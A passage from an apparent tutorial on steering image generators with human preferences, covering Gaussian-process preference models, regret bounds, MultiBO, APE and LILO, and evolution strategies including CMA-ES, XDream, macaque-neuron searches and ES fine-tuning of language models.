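If Alice chooses between images instead of scoring them, there are no scores y to put into the formulas. In the standard model, which Chu and Ghahramani introduced in 2005, the utility still has a Gaussian process prior, and each choice of a over b multiplies the prior by the probability of that choice. This probability can be calculated with the earlier formula with Φ (the probit model) or its Bradley–Terry version.

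When the person gives scores, the posterior has an exact formula, because a normal prior combined with normal errors gives another normal distribution. Choices multiply the prior by Φ instead, which makes the posterior lopsided, and with many overlapping choices its averages have no closed form. The usual remedy is the Laplace approximation, which centres a normal distribution on the most probable utilities and matches the curvature of the log-probability there.

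Suppose Alice compares images A and B, which come from distant settings and have independent prior utilities with standard deviation 2, and picks A once. With σ = 1, the exact average of A's lead over B is then 2.0 points, but the most probable lead is 1.5. The Laplace approximation is centred on the most probable lead, so it underestimates the average.

The search must also choose two images for each question. It can show the current favourite with the setting that has the highest expected improvement. *LILO* (Kobalczyk, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes another rule, which is to choose the pair whose better member has the highest expected utility, E[max(f(a), f(b))]. With the posterior from the worked example, this is 6.74 for settings 0.6 and 1.0 and 6.58 for 0.5 and 0.6. The second pair has the higher average utility, but its two images are so alike that choosing between them gains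 little.

*Preferential Bayesian Optimization* instead uses a surrogate that models the probability that one setting beats another as a function of both settings. This function can represent cyclic preferences, but it has twice as many inputs, 16 for Alice's eight sliders. In the paper's experiments, modelling correlations between the outcomes of different duels sharply reduced the number of comparisons needed.

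### The GP-UCB regret bound

Srinivas, Kakade and colleagues (2009), in *Gaussian Process Optimization in the Bandit Setting*, proved the first sub-linear regret bounds for this kind of search. Their algorithm, GP-UCB, is the upper-confidence-bound rule with a β that grows slowly over time. The simplest version of their theorem assumes the following:

1. The search chooses from a finite set of |D| settings.
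2. The utility is a random draw from a Gaussian process with mean zero, and the search uses the true kernel, scaled so that k(z, z) ≤ 1.
3. The utility stays the same throughout.
4. Each score equals the utility plus an independent Gaussian error with a known, constant σ.
5. At question t the search finds the exact maximum of m(z) + √β_t·s(z), with β_t = 2·log(|D|t²π²/(6δ)).

Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, the cumulative regret satisfies

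R_T ≤ √(C₁·T·β_T·γ_T) for every T, with C₁ = 8/log(1 + σ⁻²).

The new quantity is γ_T, the maximum information gain. It is the most that any T scores could reveal about the utility:

γ_T = max ½·log det(I + σ⁻²C),

where the maximum is over all choices of T settings to score. For a smooth kernel γ_T grows slowly, because after a while new scores mostly repeat what earlier ones revealed.

The proof has three steps. First, β_t is large enough that, with probability 1 − δ, every utility stays within √β_t·s of its estimated mean at every question. The optimistic value of the chosen setting is at least as high as that of the best setting, so the regret of one question is at most 2√β_t·s(z_t). This regret can therefore be large only if the model was uncertain about the chosen setting. Second, a score from an uncertain setting is informative, and the total information cannot exceed γ_T, which limits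 the sum of the s² terms. Third, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality turns this limit into the bound on the total regret.

For the squared exponential kernel, the bound grows as √(T(log T)^(n+1)), up to smaller factors, so the average regret tends to zero. The regret of the best image shown so far is at most the average, so it tends to zero too.

For 50 questions, however, the bound is too loose to be useful. If each of Alice's eight sliders has five positions, |D| = 390,625. Dividing her utilities by 2 to satisfy the second assumption gives σ = 0.5. Scoring one image 50 times yields an information gain of 2.65, so γ₅₀ is at least 2.65 for any kernel with full prior variance. With δ = 0.1, the bound then allows an average regret of about 7 points on her ten-point scale. Designers also rarely use the theorem's β. In the one-slider example with 101 positions, the theorem's formula gives √β = 4.5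 at the fourth question, which would send the search to the edge of the range.

The second assumption is the hardest to defend when the evaluator is a person. Srinivas and colleagues also analyse a fixed function that is not a random draw, provided its roughness, as measured by the kernel, is bounded. This is more realistic, but it still requires choosing a kernel.

### Choices need the same order of samples

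Until recently, the guarantees for choices were much weaker than those for scores. Earlier bounds for the Bradley–Terry model included a factor of κ², where κ measures how flat the logistic curve gets. The curve is almost flat when one image is far better than the other, so Alice's choice then gives almost no information about the size of the gap. If utilities range over 10 points, κ exceeds 22,000.

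*Bayesian Optimization from Human Feedback* (Kayal, Vakili and colleagues, 2025) removed this factor from the leading rate by gradually restricting the questions to close contests, where it is only about 4. The algorithm works in rounds, repeatedly asking about the pair whose outcome is most uncertain, without using the current round's answers to choose the next pair. At the end of each round it fits the model and discards every option that has at least one rival it is unlikely to beat. For T = 50, the rounds contain 8, 20 and 22 questions.

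The regret is of order √(Γ(T)·T), where Γ(T) is the information gain for comparisons, which grows at the same rate as for scores. To find an option that loses to the best one with probability at most ½ + ε, the algorithm needs on the order of 1/ε² comparisons with a squared exponential kernel and 1/ε^(2+n/ν) with a Matérn kernel, ignoring logarithmic factors. The Matérn figure matches the known lower bound for scores. For common kernels, learning from comparisons therefore takes the same order of samples as learning from scores, although each comparison provides at most one bit.

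Bounds of "the same order" can still differ by a large constant factor, and the theorem holds only when T is large enough. It also assumes a known kernel, a bounded and fixed utility, and choices that follow the logistic curve exactly. Kayal and colleagues call the match with the lower bound informal, because that bound assumes Gaussian errors and the logistic model implies a different distribution. Their algorithm had lower regret than an earlier one on synthetic functions and on Yelp restaurant reviews, where users' ratings served as the utilities. For Alice, the result mainly removes a theoretical reason to prefer scores.

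### When the model misleads

The predictions in the worked example depend heavily on the kernel. With ℓ = 0.05 instead of 0.3, each score has almost no effect on the model's predictions at the other two scored settings. The prediction at setting 0.6 changes from 6.5 ± 0.8 to 5.2 ± 2.0, and the search loses most of the benefit of having a model. If the length-scale is too long and Alice's utility has separate peaks for sun and rain, the model smooths over the dip between them and gives its prediction there too little uncertainty.

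Brochu and colleagues describe the usual way to set the length-scales, which is to collect some answers at random settings and choose the values that make those answers most probable. Three scores are far too few for this. In the example, they are only 1.04 times as probable with ℓ = 0.05 as with ℓ = 0.3, so they provide no basis for choosing between two models that disagree about what to do next. With eight sliders there may be eight length-scales to fit, plus v and σ. Comparisons can't separate v from σ, because doubling all utilities and the noise together leaves every choice probability unchanged. Brochu and colleagues recommend a prior distribution over the length-scales, which keeps the fitted values from becoming extreme but makes them depend heavily on the designer's guess.

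More dimensions make all of this worse. Two random settings of eight sliders are typically about 1.15 apart, and with ℓ = 0.3, utilities at that distance have a correlation of 0.0006. Fifty answers then give almost no information about most of the space. With ℓ = 1, the correlation is 0.51 and the model can generalise, but only if Alice's utility changes slowly over the whole range of each slider. The alternative is a search space in which only a few directions affect her utility.

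### MultiBO

MultiBO, the system built for Alice's street, searches a small space and has the person choose among several images. Rajagopalan and colleagues start from the best image that prompting has produced and do not train the generator, SDXL, any further. Instead, they change its self-attention features, the internal numbers that let each region of the image use information from the others. These features influence layout, shape, colour and texture.

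The search warps the features together, as if they were printed on a rubber sheet, rather than setting them one by one. An affine transformation can shift the whole sheet by up to 75% of its width, scale it by up to a factor of four, rotate it by up to 60 degrees, or shear it. A thin-plate spline with nine control points then bends the sheet locally. The code z consists of the parameters of these warps, which the system applies during the first 20% of the denoising steps.

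Each of the 50 rounds goes as follows:

1. The system generates K = 4 images from four settings of the warp.
2. The user picks the N images closest to the target. N is usually one, but can be more if several are equally good or each gets something right.
3. A Gaussian process absorbs the choice. For a single pick, the probability of choosing image w is exp(f_w)/Σ exp(f_j), the extension of the logistic model to several options.
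4. The system finds the setting with the highest expected improvement and places four points between it and the current favourite. It then shifts them at random along the directions in which the predicted utility changes most.

The last step keeps the four images from looking alike and avoids a slow joint search for the best set of four. The process starts with ten sets of settings spread evenly over the space.

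For picks of several images, the paper uses a different formula, exp(Σ_A f)/(Π(1 + exp(f_j)) − 1), where A is the set picked. According to the paper, this reduces to the single-pick formula when A has one member, but it doesn't, because the denominator still sums over all 15 possible sets. If all four utilities are zero, the formula gives each single pick a probability of 1/15 instead of 1/4. It also treats more picks as a sign that all the images are good, whereas a user may pick three because they are equally mediocre.

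Rajagopalan and colleagues compared MultiBO with five existing methods. Diffusion-DPO and IterComp train the generator on preference data from many people. DNO, DAS and DEMON leave the generator unchanged and steer it at generation time towards high scores from a reward model. DEMON can also use a person's picks. They also ran MultiBO with an automatic score instead of a person.

The table separates the automatic measures from the human judgements. CLIP similarity compares images using a network trained on pictures and captions. LPIPS is a learned measure of visual difference, so lower is better. For the last column, 30 volunteers chose the two final images closest to the target. A method received rank 1 or 2 if its image was chosen and 3 if not.

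| Method | What guided it | CLIP similarity | LPIPS | Mean rank from raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiBO | A person's picks | 0.936 | 0.550 | 1.31 |
| MultiBO | LPIPS to the target | 0.911 | 0.592 | 2.36 |
| DEMON | A person's picks | Not reported | Not reported | 2.67 |
| DEMON | Predicted beauty | 0.811 | 0.679 | 2.79 |
| IterComp | Preference training | 0.854 | 0.699 | 2.81 |
| DNO | Predicted preference | 0.883 | 0.645 | 2.87 |
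| DAS | Predicted preference | 0.876 | 0.663 | 2.98 |
| Diffusion-DPO | Preference training | 0.837 | 0.754 | Not rated |

The raters clearly preferred MultiBO's results, which had a win rate of 71% against 32% for the runner-up, and they agreed fairly well with one another (Kendall's W was 0.65). But most of the other methods received no information about the target, so they were bound to miss it. The fairest comparison is with DEMON using a person's picks, which MultiBO beat easily.

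Oddly, the version guided by a person reached a better LPIPS than the version guided by LPIPS itself. The paper presents this as evidence that people notice things the metric misses. That could explain better ratings from people, but it is a strange explanation for a better LPIPS score. The automatic version may have got stuck.

The conference's lay summary refers to tests with 30 users, but in the paper these 30 people judged finished images and did not steer the search. The paper doesn't report how many people steered it. The people who steered worked towards a chosen target image, which is easier than working from memory, as Alice does.

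The ablations, which changed one part of the system at a time, rely on automatic measures and example images. With two images per question instead of four, CLIP similarity after 50 rounds fell from 0.94 to 0.81, and LPIPS rose from 0.55 to 0.68. Six images barely helped (LPIPS 0.54), and ten were worse than four (0.64), which the authors attribute to users having too much to choose from. The comparison holds the number of questions constant, so a user shown four images per question sees twice as many in total as a user shown two.

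Searching a 100-dimensional subspace of the latent code, rather than the warps, gave a CLIP similarity of only 0.80, which supports the choice of a small space. Warping the early attention layers destroyed the image's structure, and warping the last ones changed almost nothing, so the system uses layers 34 to 64. Editing for too many denoising steps also spoiled the images.

MultiBO still failed on some targets. Sometimes all four images were about equally close to the target, so the picks carried little information and the search stalled. In other cases the warps may have been unable to produce the necessary change, or 50 rounds may have been too few. The paper suggests using existing reward models as a prior for the Gaussian process.

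### Getting more from each answer

Another way to save questions is to plan them for maximum information. Schacht, Sheebaelhamd and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Personalization of Generative Models via Optimal Experimental Design*, assume that the utility is a weighted sum of an image's CLIP features, and try to learn the weights. Their method, ED-PBRL, uses Fisher information, which measures how precisely a set of choices can determine the weights. If all K options are equally likely to win, the information from one question is

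(1/K)·Σ φ_j φ_jᵀ − φ̄φ̄ᵀ,

where φ_j is the feature list of option j and φ̄ is their average. This is the covariance of the features, so the most informative questions show options that differ widely in the features that matter. The basic version plans all its questions before the user answers any.

In tests, the language model GPT-4.1-mini simulated a user who wanted one of ten styles, such as watercolour or cyberpunk. ED-PBRL predicted the simulated user's choices among four new images about 60% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Its accuracy stayed near 60% with 10 training episodes instead of 50, while accuracy with random questions fell. Ten episodes contain 60 choices, which is close to Alice's budget.

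No people took part, though, and a style is close to an ideal case for a linear model of CLIP features, while the shape of one particular roof may not be. Srinivas and colleagues also point out that reducing uncertainty everywhere wastes questions when the aim is only to find the maximum. ED-PBRL therefore makes more sense if Alice wants many pictures in the same style than if she wants a picture of a single street.

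LILO lets the user answer in ordinary language. After each batch of results, a language model asks the user questions, then uses all the replies so far to judge which result the user would prefer in each of up to 64 pairs. A Gaussian process learns from these judgements and chooses the next batch. A remark such as "the light matters more than the roof, and it should never be noon" settles many comparisons at once.

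Across ten test problems, mostly in engineering design, Kobalczyk and colleagues found that one message per batch could do better than 8 to 16 comparisons or exact scores. The advantage shrank as the other methods accumulated answers. Asking the language model to compare pairs worked better than asking it for scores. When the language model chose the next designs itself, without the Gaussian process, its first guesses were good but it improved little on them afterwards.

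The figure of 8 to 16 is probably too optimistic for people, because the simulated user was a language model that had read a description of the true utility function and could explain its preferences perfectly. Alice is searching because she can't explain hers that well. LILO suits people who can state their priorities but not turn them into a formula, and it depends on the language model interpreting those priorities correctly.

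*Adaptive Prompt Elicitation for Text-to-Image Generation* (Wen, Hegemann and colleagues, 2026) describes APE, a system that works out what to put in a prompt by asking the user to choose between images. A language model lists features that the prompt leaves open, such as lighting or artistic style, and estimates the probability that the user wants each option. APE asks about the feature with the largest α·H, where H is the entropy of those probabilities and α is the feature's estimated importance. The user sees one example image per option and clicks on one. The language model then adds the answer to a list of requirements, which the user can edit, and writes a new prompt from the list.

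APE is the only method in this group that was tested with people steering towards their own goals. In the study, 128 participants were randomly assigned to APE or ordinary prompting and had up to 15 minutes to create an image of their own design. APE users rated the match with their intentions 19.8% higher, at 21.8 against 18.2 on a scale from 4 to 28. They requested 4.9 images on average, compared with 8.1 in the prompting group. Workload did not differ significantly between the groups, though this doesn't establish that it was equal.

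The saving in images is smaller than it appears, because APE users also answered about 10.6 visual questions each, and every question required several example images. Participants found only 53% of the questions useful. Tests with simulated users also gave little evidence that the entropy rule matters much. On a set of professional design tasks, similarity to the target rose from 0.47 for the original prompt to 0.60 when a language model chose questions without the rule, and to 0.61 with APE, so most of the gain came from asking questions at all.

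APE is limited to what a prompt can express, and it fails when none of the suggested options match what the user has in mind. MultiBO starts from the point where better wording no longer helps, so Alice could use APE first and then move to MultiBO if she has patience left. Neither paper tested that combination.

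## Searching with evolution strategies

Bayesian optimisation gets more information from 50 answers by assuming a kernel, but it performs worse when the kernel is wrong. Evolution strategies need no kernel, which makes them simple and usable in very large spaces. However, they usually need more answers because they discard most of the information from earlier ones.

### The basic step

Let z be the current setting. The search draws N random directions u₁, …, u_N, each a list of n independent standard normal numbers, and generates the images at z + h·uᵢ. The number h, usually called the step size, determines how far the variants lie from z. Alice scores each image, and the search computes

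ĝ = (1/(N·h)) · Σ (yᵢ − ȳ)·uᵢ,

where ȳ is the average of the scores. Images that beat the average pull the setting towards them, and images that fall short push it away. The new setting is z + α·ĝ, where α is the learning rate.

This sum estimates the gradient of a smoothed utility, the average utility of the variants around z:

F_h(z) = E[f(z + h·u)] = ∫ f(x)·φ_h(x − z) dx,

where φ_h is the normal density with standard deviation h. In the integral, z appears only inside the density. Differentiating with respect to z therefore never touches Alice's utility:

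∇φ_h(x − z) = φ_h(x − z)·(x − z)/h².

Substituting x − z = h·u gives ∇F_h(z) = E[f(z + h·u)·u]/h, and averaging over N sampled variants gives the estimate above. Since u averages to zero, subtracting a constant from every score doesn't change the expected estimate, but it removes the variation due to the scores' general level. Subtracting the batch average also shrinks the estimate by a factor of (N − 1)/N, which a larger learning rate can offset.

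Smoothing has the same trade-off as the spacing in a finite difference. For the two single-slider utilities used earlier, smoothing with h = 0.3 shrinks the gentle hump 5 + 2·sin(πz) from a height of 2 points to 1.3, but it shrinks the faster wave 5 + 2·sin(3πz) to 0.04 points, leaving almost no slope to follow. With h = 0.1, the faster wave keeps a height of 1.3, but Alice's errors affect the estimate more because it divides them by a smaller h.

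A rough calculation for all eight sliders shows how much a larger h can improve the estimate. Suppose her utility rises by 4 points per unit of distance in the steepest direction, and she uses all 50 scores for one estimate with σ = 1. The estimated direction is then typically about 47 degrees away from the true one with h = 0.1, and about 28 degrees away with h = 0.3, provided her utility is nearly linear over that distance.

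### One step by hand

Suppose Alice has just two sliders, one for the pitch of the roof and one for the warmth of the light. The search is at (0.5, 0.5) with h = 0.2, and draws four directions:

| Image | Direction u | Setting | Score | Minus average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1.2, 0.4) | (0.74, 0.58) | 7 | +1.5 |
| B | (−0.3, 0.9) | (0.44, 0.68) | 6 | +0.5 |
| C | (−1.1, −0.6) | (0.28, 0.38) | 4 | −1.5 |
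| D | (0.4, −1.0) | (0.58, 0.30) | 5 | −0.5 |

Multiplying each direction by its value in the last column and adding the results gives (3.10, 2.45). Dividing by N·h = 0.8 gives a slope estimate of (3.9, 3.1). The scores in the table are Alice's true utilities rounded to whole numbers, assuming her utility is 5.5 at the current setting and rises with a slope of (4, 3). An estimate from four samples isn't usually this close to the true slope. With α = 0.05, the search moves to (0.69, 0.65), where her utility is about 6.7.

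Suppose she mistakenly gives B the 7 and A the 6. Their true utilities differ by only 0.9 points, so with σ = 1 she would put them in the wrong order about 26% of the time. The estimate becomes (2.0, 3.7), 25 degrees from the true slope. The step still raises her utility, but by 0.95 points instead of 1.23. If she instead swaps the scores of A and C, the best and worst images, the estimate becomes (−4.8, −0.7) and the step lowers her utility by about a point. She would rank C above A only about 4% of the time.

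Many evolution strategies replace the scores with ranks. With four images, the best gets a weight of 1.5, the next 0.5, then −0.5 and −1.5. This changes nothing in the example because her scores were already evenly spaced. But suppose she types 0 for D when she meant 5. With raw scores, the mistake turns the direction by 41 degrees and makes the step 1.8 times as long. With ranks, it only moves D from third place to last, which turns the direction by 22 degrees, and the step can't become much longer.

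Ranks therefore limit the effect of one wild score. They also prevent any consistent stretching of Alice's scale, such as a reluctance to give more than an 8, from affecting the search. But they can't correct a wrong ranking, because the algorithm has no other information to check it against, and they can make noise harder to notice. If she likes all four images equally, her scores will probably be close together and produce a short step. Her ranking will be random, but it will get the same weights as a confident one.

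### What CMA-ES adds

The basic step samples equally far in every direction. This is inefficient if a small change to the roof matters as much to Alice as a large change to the light. CMA-ES, short for covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy, learns the shape of the sampling cloud as it goes. Dinu, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *An Adaptive Re-evaluation Method for Evolution Strategy under Additive Noise*, describe each generation as follows:

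1. Draw N candidates from a normal distribution with centre m and covariance h²C.
2. Rank them.
3. Move m to a weighted average of the best ones, giving more weight to higher ranks.
4. Update the covariance matrix C and the step size h.

The covariance update stretches the cloud along directions in which successful candidates lay and narrows it along the others. For eight sliders, C contains 36 separate numbers. With the usual default population of 10, Alice's 50 scores cover only five generations, which is not much data for learning 36 numbers. Stable Diffusion's starting noise has 16,384 numbers, so C would contain about 134 million, too many for full CMA-ES to be practical.

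The step size h depends on a running sum of recent moves, called an evolution path. If successive moves point the same way, the sum grows longer than it would for random moves. This suggests the search is taking many small steps where a few large ones would do, so h increases. If the moves keep cancelling out, the search is probably jumping back and forth across a peak, so h decreases.

This inference depends on the moves reflecting the utility. When errors dominate the rankings, successive moves are close to random, and the path has about the length that the rule treats as normal. The step size then fluctuates instead of shrinking near a peak or growing on a long slope. Drift can also leave the step size too small. Suppose the search has settled on a sunny street, with a small h, and Alice then remembers that the street was always wet. All the new candidates are sunny, so her ranking gives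 little information about rain, and the step size needs several consistent generations to grow again.

Robotics provides some evidence of this. Batra, Fontaine and colleagues (2023), in *Proximal Policy Gradient Arborescence for Quality Diversity Reinforcement Learning*, used CMA-ES to adjust a handful of coefficients, as few as three, while training simulated robots to walk in many different ways. Training consistently diverged, even though the noisy rewards should have been manageable in so few dimensions. Batra and colleagues suspect the step-size rule, which relies on a fairly quiet and stationary objective. Their objective was noisy, and it changed after every round because it rewarded behaviours the search had not yet found. Training became more stable when they replaced CMA-ES with a closely related method without evolution paths. This fits their explanation, but it doesn't show whether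 the noise or the changing objective caused the divergence.

### Three ways to pay for noise

The most common remedy is to evaluate each candidate M times and average the scores, which reduces the noise from σ to σ/√M. According to Dinu and colleagues, M should be large enough to make the remaining noise much smaller than the differences between candidates. In the worked example, images B and D differ by 0.58 points. Reducing Alice's noise to half that difference takes 12 scores per image, or 48 for all four, so a single step would use her whole scoring budget. The calculation assumes that the errors in her repeated scores are independent, which is doubtful if she recognises an image she has already scored.

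A larger population reduces noise by averaging over more candidates instead of over repeated scores of the same ones. Using four times as many candidates halves the random error in the estimated direction but takes four times as many ratings. The extra candidates also cover more directions, so scoring new images is often better than scoring the same images again.

With a smaller learning rate, the search moves only part of the way in each generation, so errors from different generations partly cancel before it has gone far. *CMA-ES with Learning Rate Adaptation* (2024) found that the best learning rate is roughly proportional to the signal-to-noise ratio of the updates, and its method adjusts the rate to keep that ratio constant. If Alice's errors dominate and her σ doubles, the ratio falls to about a quarter. The learning rate should then fall to about a quarter too, so covering the same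 distance takes about four times as many generations.

All three remedies are forms of averaging, and none avoids the lower bounds on queries described earlier. Dinu and colleagues tested standard CMA-ES on a simple bowl-shaped function of 20 variables. Without noise, it came within 0.000002 of the best value after 10,000 evaluations. With a noise standard deviation of 1, it evaluated each candidate 10,000 times and came within 0.00003 after a billion evaluations. Their own method, which chooses M to give the largest expected improvement per evaluation, came within 0.0000001 after the same number of evaluations.

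The paper also compares its method with four other ways of handling noise on ten test functions. With 20 variables and 10 million evaluations, its method got within 0.00004 of the optimum in about 27% of runs. The figure was 14% for learning-rate adaptation, 12% for a fixed schedule of increasing repeats, and zero for population-size adaptation. It was 9% for the fourth method, which re-evaluates a random subset of the candidates and raises M only if their ranks change. Something similar would be easy to do with a person, since showing Alice a few earlier images again would reveal how consistent she is. The tests require far more accuracy than she needs and use artificial functions, so the percentages don't predict how the methods would rank with 50 answers.

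### Evolving images for an artificial neuron

Evolutionary search can steer an image generator well when feedback is plentiful. *XDream* (Xiao and Kreiman, 2020) replaced the person with a unit in an image-recognition network and scored each image by the unit's activation, a number the network computes from the image. The search adjusted the code, the 4,096 numbers that a generator turns into an image. By default, it used a genetic algorithm, which combines the codes of high-scoring images and adds random changes, without estimating a gradient.

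One unit had learned to detect goldfish. XDream started from random codes and ran for 500 generations of 20 images, 10,000 in all. The final image produced an activation of 72.42. The best of 10,000 randomly chosen photographs reached 30.67, and the best of more than 1.4 million, a picture of a goldfish, reached 40.55. The activation levelled off at around generation 300, so about 6,000 images would have been enough.

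Xiao and Kreiman tested 100 units in each of several layers of several networks. XDream's images activated most of these units more strongly than the best photograph did, except in the early layers of two networks. In a test closer to Alice's problem, they chose a target picture and scored each image by how much it differed from the target. The search recovered the target within 10,000 images.

Searches from different random starts ended with similar activations, typically within 10% of one another, but with different images. In the deeper layers, the image generated from the midpoint between two final codes activated the unit less than either result did, which suggests that the objective has several separate peaks. Starting from photographs instead of random codes helped in the deeper layers, but only if the photographs were among the best of the 1.4 million.

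Which optimiser did best depended on the noise. Without noise, the genetic algorithm did better than a finite-difference method and natural evolution strategies (a family that includes the basic step above) in the early and middle layers of one network, but worse than both in the later layers. Xiao and Kreiman then made the activations noisy, imitating a neuron that fires about 20 times in response to a good image. With this noise, the finite-difference method did worse than the genetic algorithm in all five layers tested and often failed to find good images. Natural evolution strategies matched the genetic algorithm in two layers and did worse in three.

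A count of 20 firings varies randomly by about 22%, compared with the 11% assumed for Alice (σ = 1 on an image worth 9 points). Even when a good image produced only five firings, which vary by about 45%, XDream still beat every photograph for around half of the units in every layer tested except the deepest.

Alice is therefore limited more by the number of answers she can give than by the noise in each. XDream used 200 times as many presentations as she has questions. If she scored one image per question, her 50 answers would cover two and a half of its generations. If she instead chose among four images per question, she would see 200 images, still only 2% of XDream's total, and each choice would convey much less information than four activations do.

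### Evolving images for neurons in monkey cortex

The same kind of loop can use the responses of living neurons as scores. Wang and Ponce (2026), in *Neuronal tuning aligns dynamically with object and texture manifolds across the visual hierarchy*, recorded from electrodes in the visual cortex of macaques. Each image appeared for a tenth of a second, and its score was the firing rate at one recording site shortly afterwards. CMA-ES used the scores to propose the next block of 25 to 40 images. No image appeared more than once within a search, so each score came from a single presentation.

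Each session ran two searches side by side, with separate generators. One was the generator from XDream, which mostly produces textures and loose shapes. The other, BigGAN, produces realistic pictures of objects from a code of 256 numbers. A search counted as successful if two consecutive blocks produced a significantly higher firing rate than the first two. Picking out the best pair of blocks afterwards makes this easier to achieve by chance. Among 154 sessions, the counts were:

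| Visual area | Texture generator | Object generator |
|---|---|---|
| V1, an early stage of visual processing | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| V4, an intermediate stage | 37 of 38 | 20 of 38 |
| PIT, a later stage | 67 of 106 | 65 of 106 |

With the same neurons and the same algorithm, the search thus succeeded or failed depending on the generator. V1 neurons respond to small local patterns, which the texture generator's code can adjust freely. A search space that produces attractive pictures may be a poor one for finding images that a particular evaluator responds to. The two generators also needed very different step sizes, about 3 for textures and 0.06 to 0.4 for objects. Wang and Ponce found these values in advance by testing on artificial networks, much as developers can tune a system on simulated users before a person uses it.

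Successful texture searches reached 80% of their eventual gain after an average of about 10 blocks in V1 and 22 in PIT, or roughly 250 to 400 images in V1 and 550 to 900 in PIT. That is far fewer than XDream's 10,000 but still many more than Alice's 50. The experimenters also defined a higher firing rate as better, whereas Alice may look at a picture for a long time because she dislikes it.

Wang and Ponce also tried to check whether a search had reached a peak by varying the final BigGAN image in both directions along 10 to 20 axes of the code and recording the responses. After successful searches, the response followed a bell-shaped curve along 52% of the axes that affected the firing rate, and rose or fell steadily along 12%. After unsuccessful searches, it followed a bell-shaped curve along 25% and rose or fell steadily along 36%, so the neuron would have responded more to images further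 along those axes. Checking so many axes would take Alice too many comparisons, but she could compare her final image with one on either side along each of the two sliders she cares about most.

### People as selectors

People have done the selecting in evolutionary art since at least the 1980s. Hideyuki Takagi's 2001 survey of interactive evolutionary computation covers uses from graphics and music to the fitting of hearing aids. User fatigue usually limited these searches to 10 or 20 generations. Picbreeder, a website from the decade after the survey, avoided this limit by letting visitors continue from images that others had evolved. A line of images could then run for many more generations than one person would sit through, but it followed many people's tastes, and Alice needs a search that follows only hers.

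*Zeroth-Order Optimization Meets Human Feedback* (Tang, Rybin and Chang, 2023) combines human selection with the gradient estimate above. In its algorithm, ZO-RankSGD, a person ranks the best k of m variants. For each pair whose order the ranking implies, the algorithm takes the direction from the worse variant to the better one, then averages these directions. A full ranking of four images gives them weights in the proportions 3, 1, −1 and −3, the same as the rank weights in the worked example.

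A ranking of the best k implies

k·m − k(k + 1)/2

ordered pairs. With six images, naming only the best gives 5 pairs, ordering the top three gives 12, and a full ranking gives 15. These pairs aren't independent, because they share images. Tang and colleagues show that if the person names only the winner, part of the estimate's variance remains however many images the search displays. In their tests, fully ranking 10 candidates worked better than naming the best of 100.

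Tang and colleagues also prove that the slope at the flattest point visited shrinks as √(n/T), where T is the number of rounds, without assuming a single peak. The proof assumes that every ranking is correct. They tested wrong rankings only in simulation, by adding normally distributed errors to the values of two mathematical functions before ranking them. ZO-RankSGD did about as well on one function as a similar method that used the noisy values themselves, and better on the other. In theory, variants very close to the current image work best, but a person can't rank pictures that look identical. They therefore recommend the smallest step size at which people can still see a difference.

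For images, they searched the starting noise of Stable Diffusion by alternating between two kinds of question. The person first ranks as many of six variants as they like, and the system estimates a direction from the ranking. It then shows images at several distances along that direction, together with the current image and the best variant, and the person picks one. If the person picks the current image, the system returns to ranking and averages the new estimate with the previous one. The second question lets the person choose the learning rate by eye and refuse a step that came from a bad ranking.

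Tang and colleagues did the ranking themselves, for 10 to 20 rounds per image. Their examples show better hands and eyes, and a glass of orange juice that the prompt had asked for but the original lacked. When they guided the search for 50 rounds with CLIP's estimate of how well a picture matched its prompt, some results were worse than the originals.

The number of rounds is within Alice's budget, so this is one of the few evolution-strategy results directly relevant to her. But the evidence is selected examples judged by the people who built the system. They compared the results with the starting images and the CLIP-guided ones, not with the best of an equal number of random variants. Without that comparison, it is unclear how much the estimated direction helped, since 10 to 20 rounds of six images already give a person about 60 to 120 pictures to choose from. The paper also gives the size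 of the search space as 576 numbers, which is puzzling because the usual starting noise has 16,384.

### Searching the weights of language models

The largest searches of this kind change the weights of a language model. In *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025) applied the basic step to models with up to 8 billion weights, using only 30 variants per update. Each variant is the whole model with random noise added to every weight. The variants answer a set of questions, a program scores the answers, and the update shifts the model's weights towards those of the higher-scoring variants. The system stores only the random seed for each variant's noise and regenerates the noise when needed. Every variant picks its most probable next word, so differences in score come from the weights, not from random word choice.

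The main test was Countdown, in which the model must combine given numbers into an arithmetic expression that equals a target. Evolution strategies raised the score of a 7-billion-weight Qwen model from 31.2% to 66.8%. PPO and GRPO, two standard reinforcement learning methods that use the model's gradients, reached at most 55.1%.

It is surprising that 30 variants are enough, because 30 random directions in 7 billion dimensions contain almost none of the true gradient. The estimated direction is within a hundredth of a degree of perpendicular to it. Qiu and colleagues suggest that only a small number of directions may matter for a given task. The search would then make progress along those, and its random movement along the rest would do no harm, as in the theorem about objectives that depend on only k combinations of the code.

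Researchers disagree about whether the wandering is harmless. In *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs*, Abdi, Gupta and colleagues (January 2026) trained a 1.5-billion-weight Qwen model on Countdown with evolution strategies. During training they also tested it on HellaSwag, which asks for the most sensible continuation of a short text. Countdown accuracy was close to its maximum by about update 200, but HellaSwag accuracy kept falling afterwards, eventually to about 10% below its best level. Under GRPO, HellaSwag accuracy stayed stable. After 500 updates, evolution strategies had moved the weights about a thousand times as far as GRPO had, and the changes were spread over most of the model.

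The January paper's performance results also differ from those of Qiu and colleagues. For the same Qwen model on Countdown, Qiu and colleagues reported 37.3% for evolution strategies and at most 14.8% for GRPO, while Abdi and colleagues got 53.0% for evolution strategies and 56.4% for GRPO. GRPO's score nearly quadrupled, so much of the advantage Qiu and colleagues found for evolution strategies may have come from a weak GRPO baseline.

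In August, *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* (Ba, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) argued that large weight changes don't have to cause forgetting. Ba and colleagues found that a small subset of the larger changes produced the gains, while most of the others had little effect. With suitable training settings, the models largely kept their other abilities. They attribute the earlier result to overfitting, in which the model adapted too closely to a small set of training questions.

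That explanation fits the January experiment, where training used only 200 examples and HellaSwag accuracy kept falling after Countdown accuracy had levelled off. But GRPO used equally little data and did not cause forgetting. Overfitting may therefore explain when the damage occurs, but not why evolution strategies are more prone to it. Stopping early and using more varied examples would be sensible precautions under either explanation.

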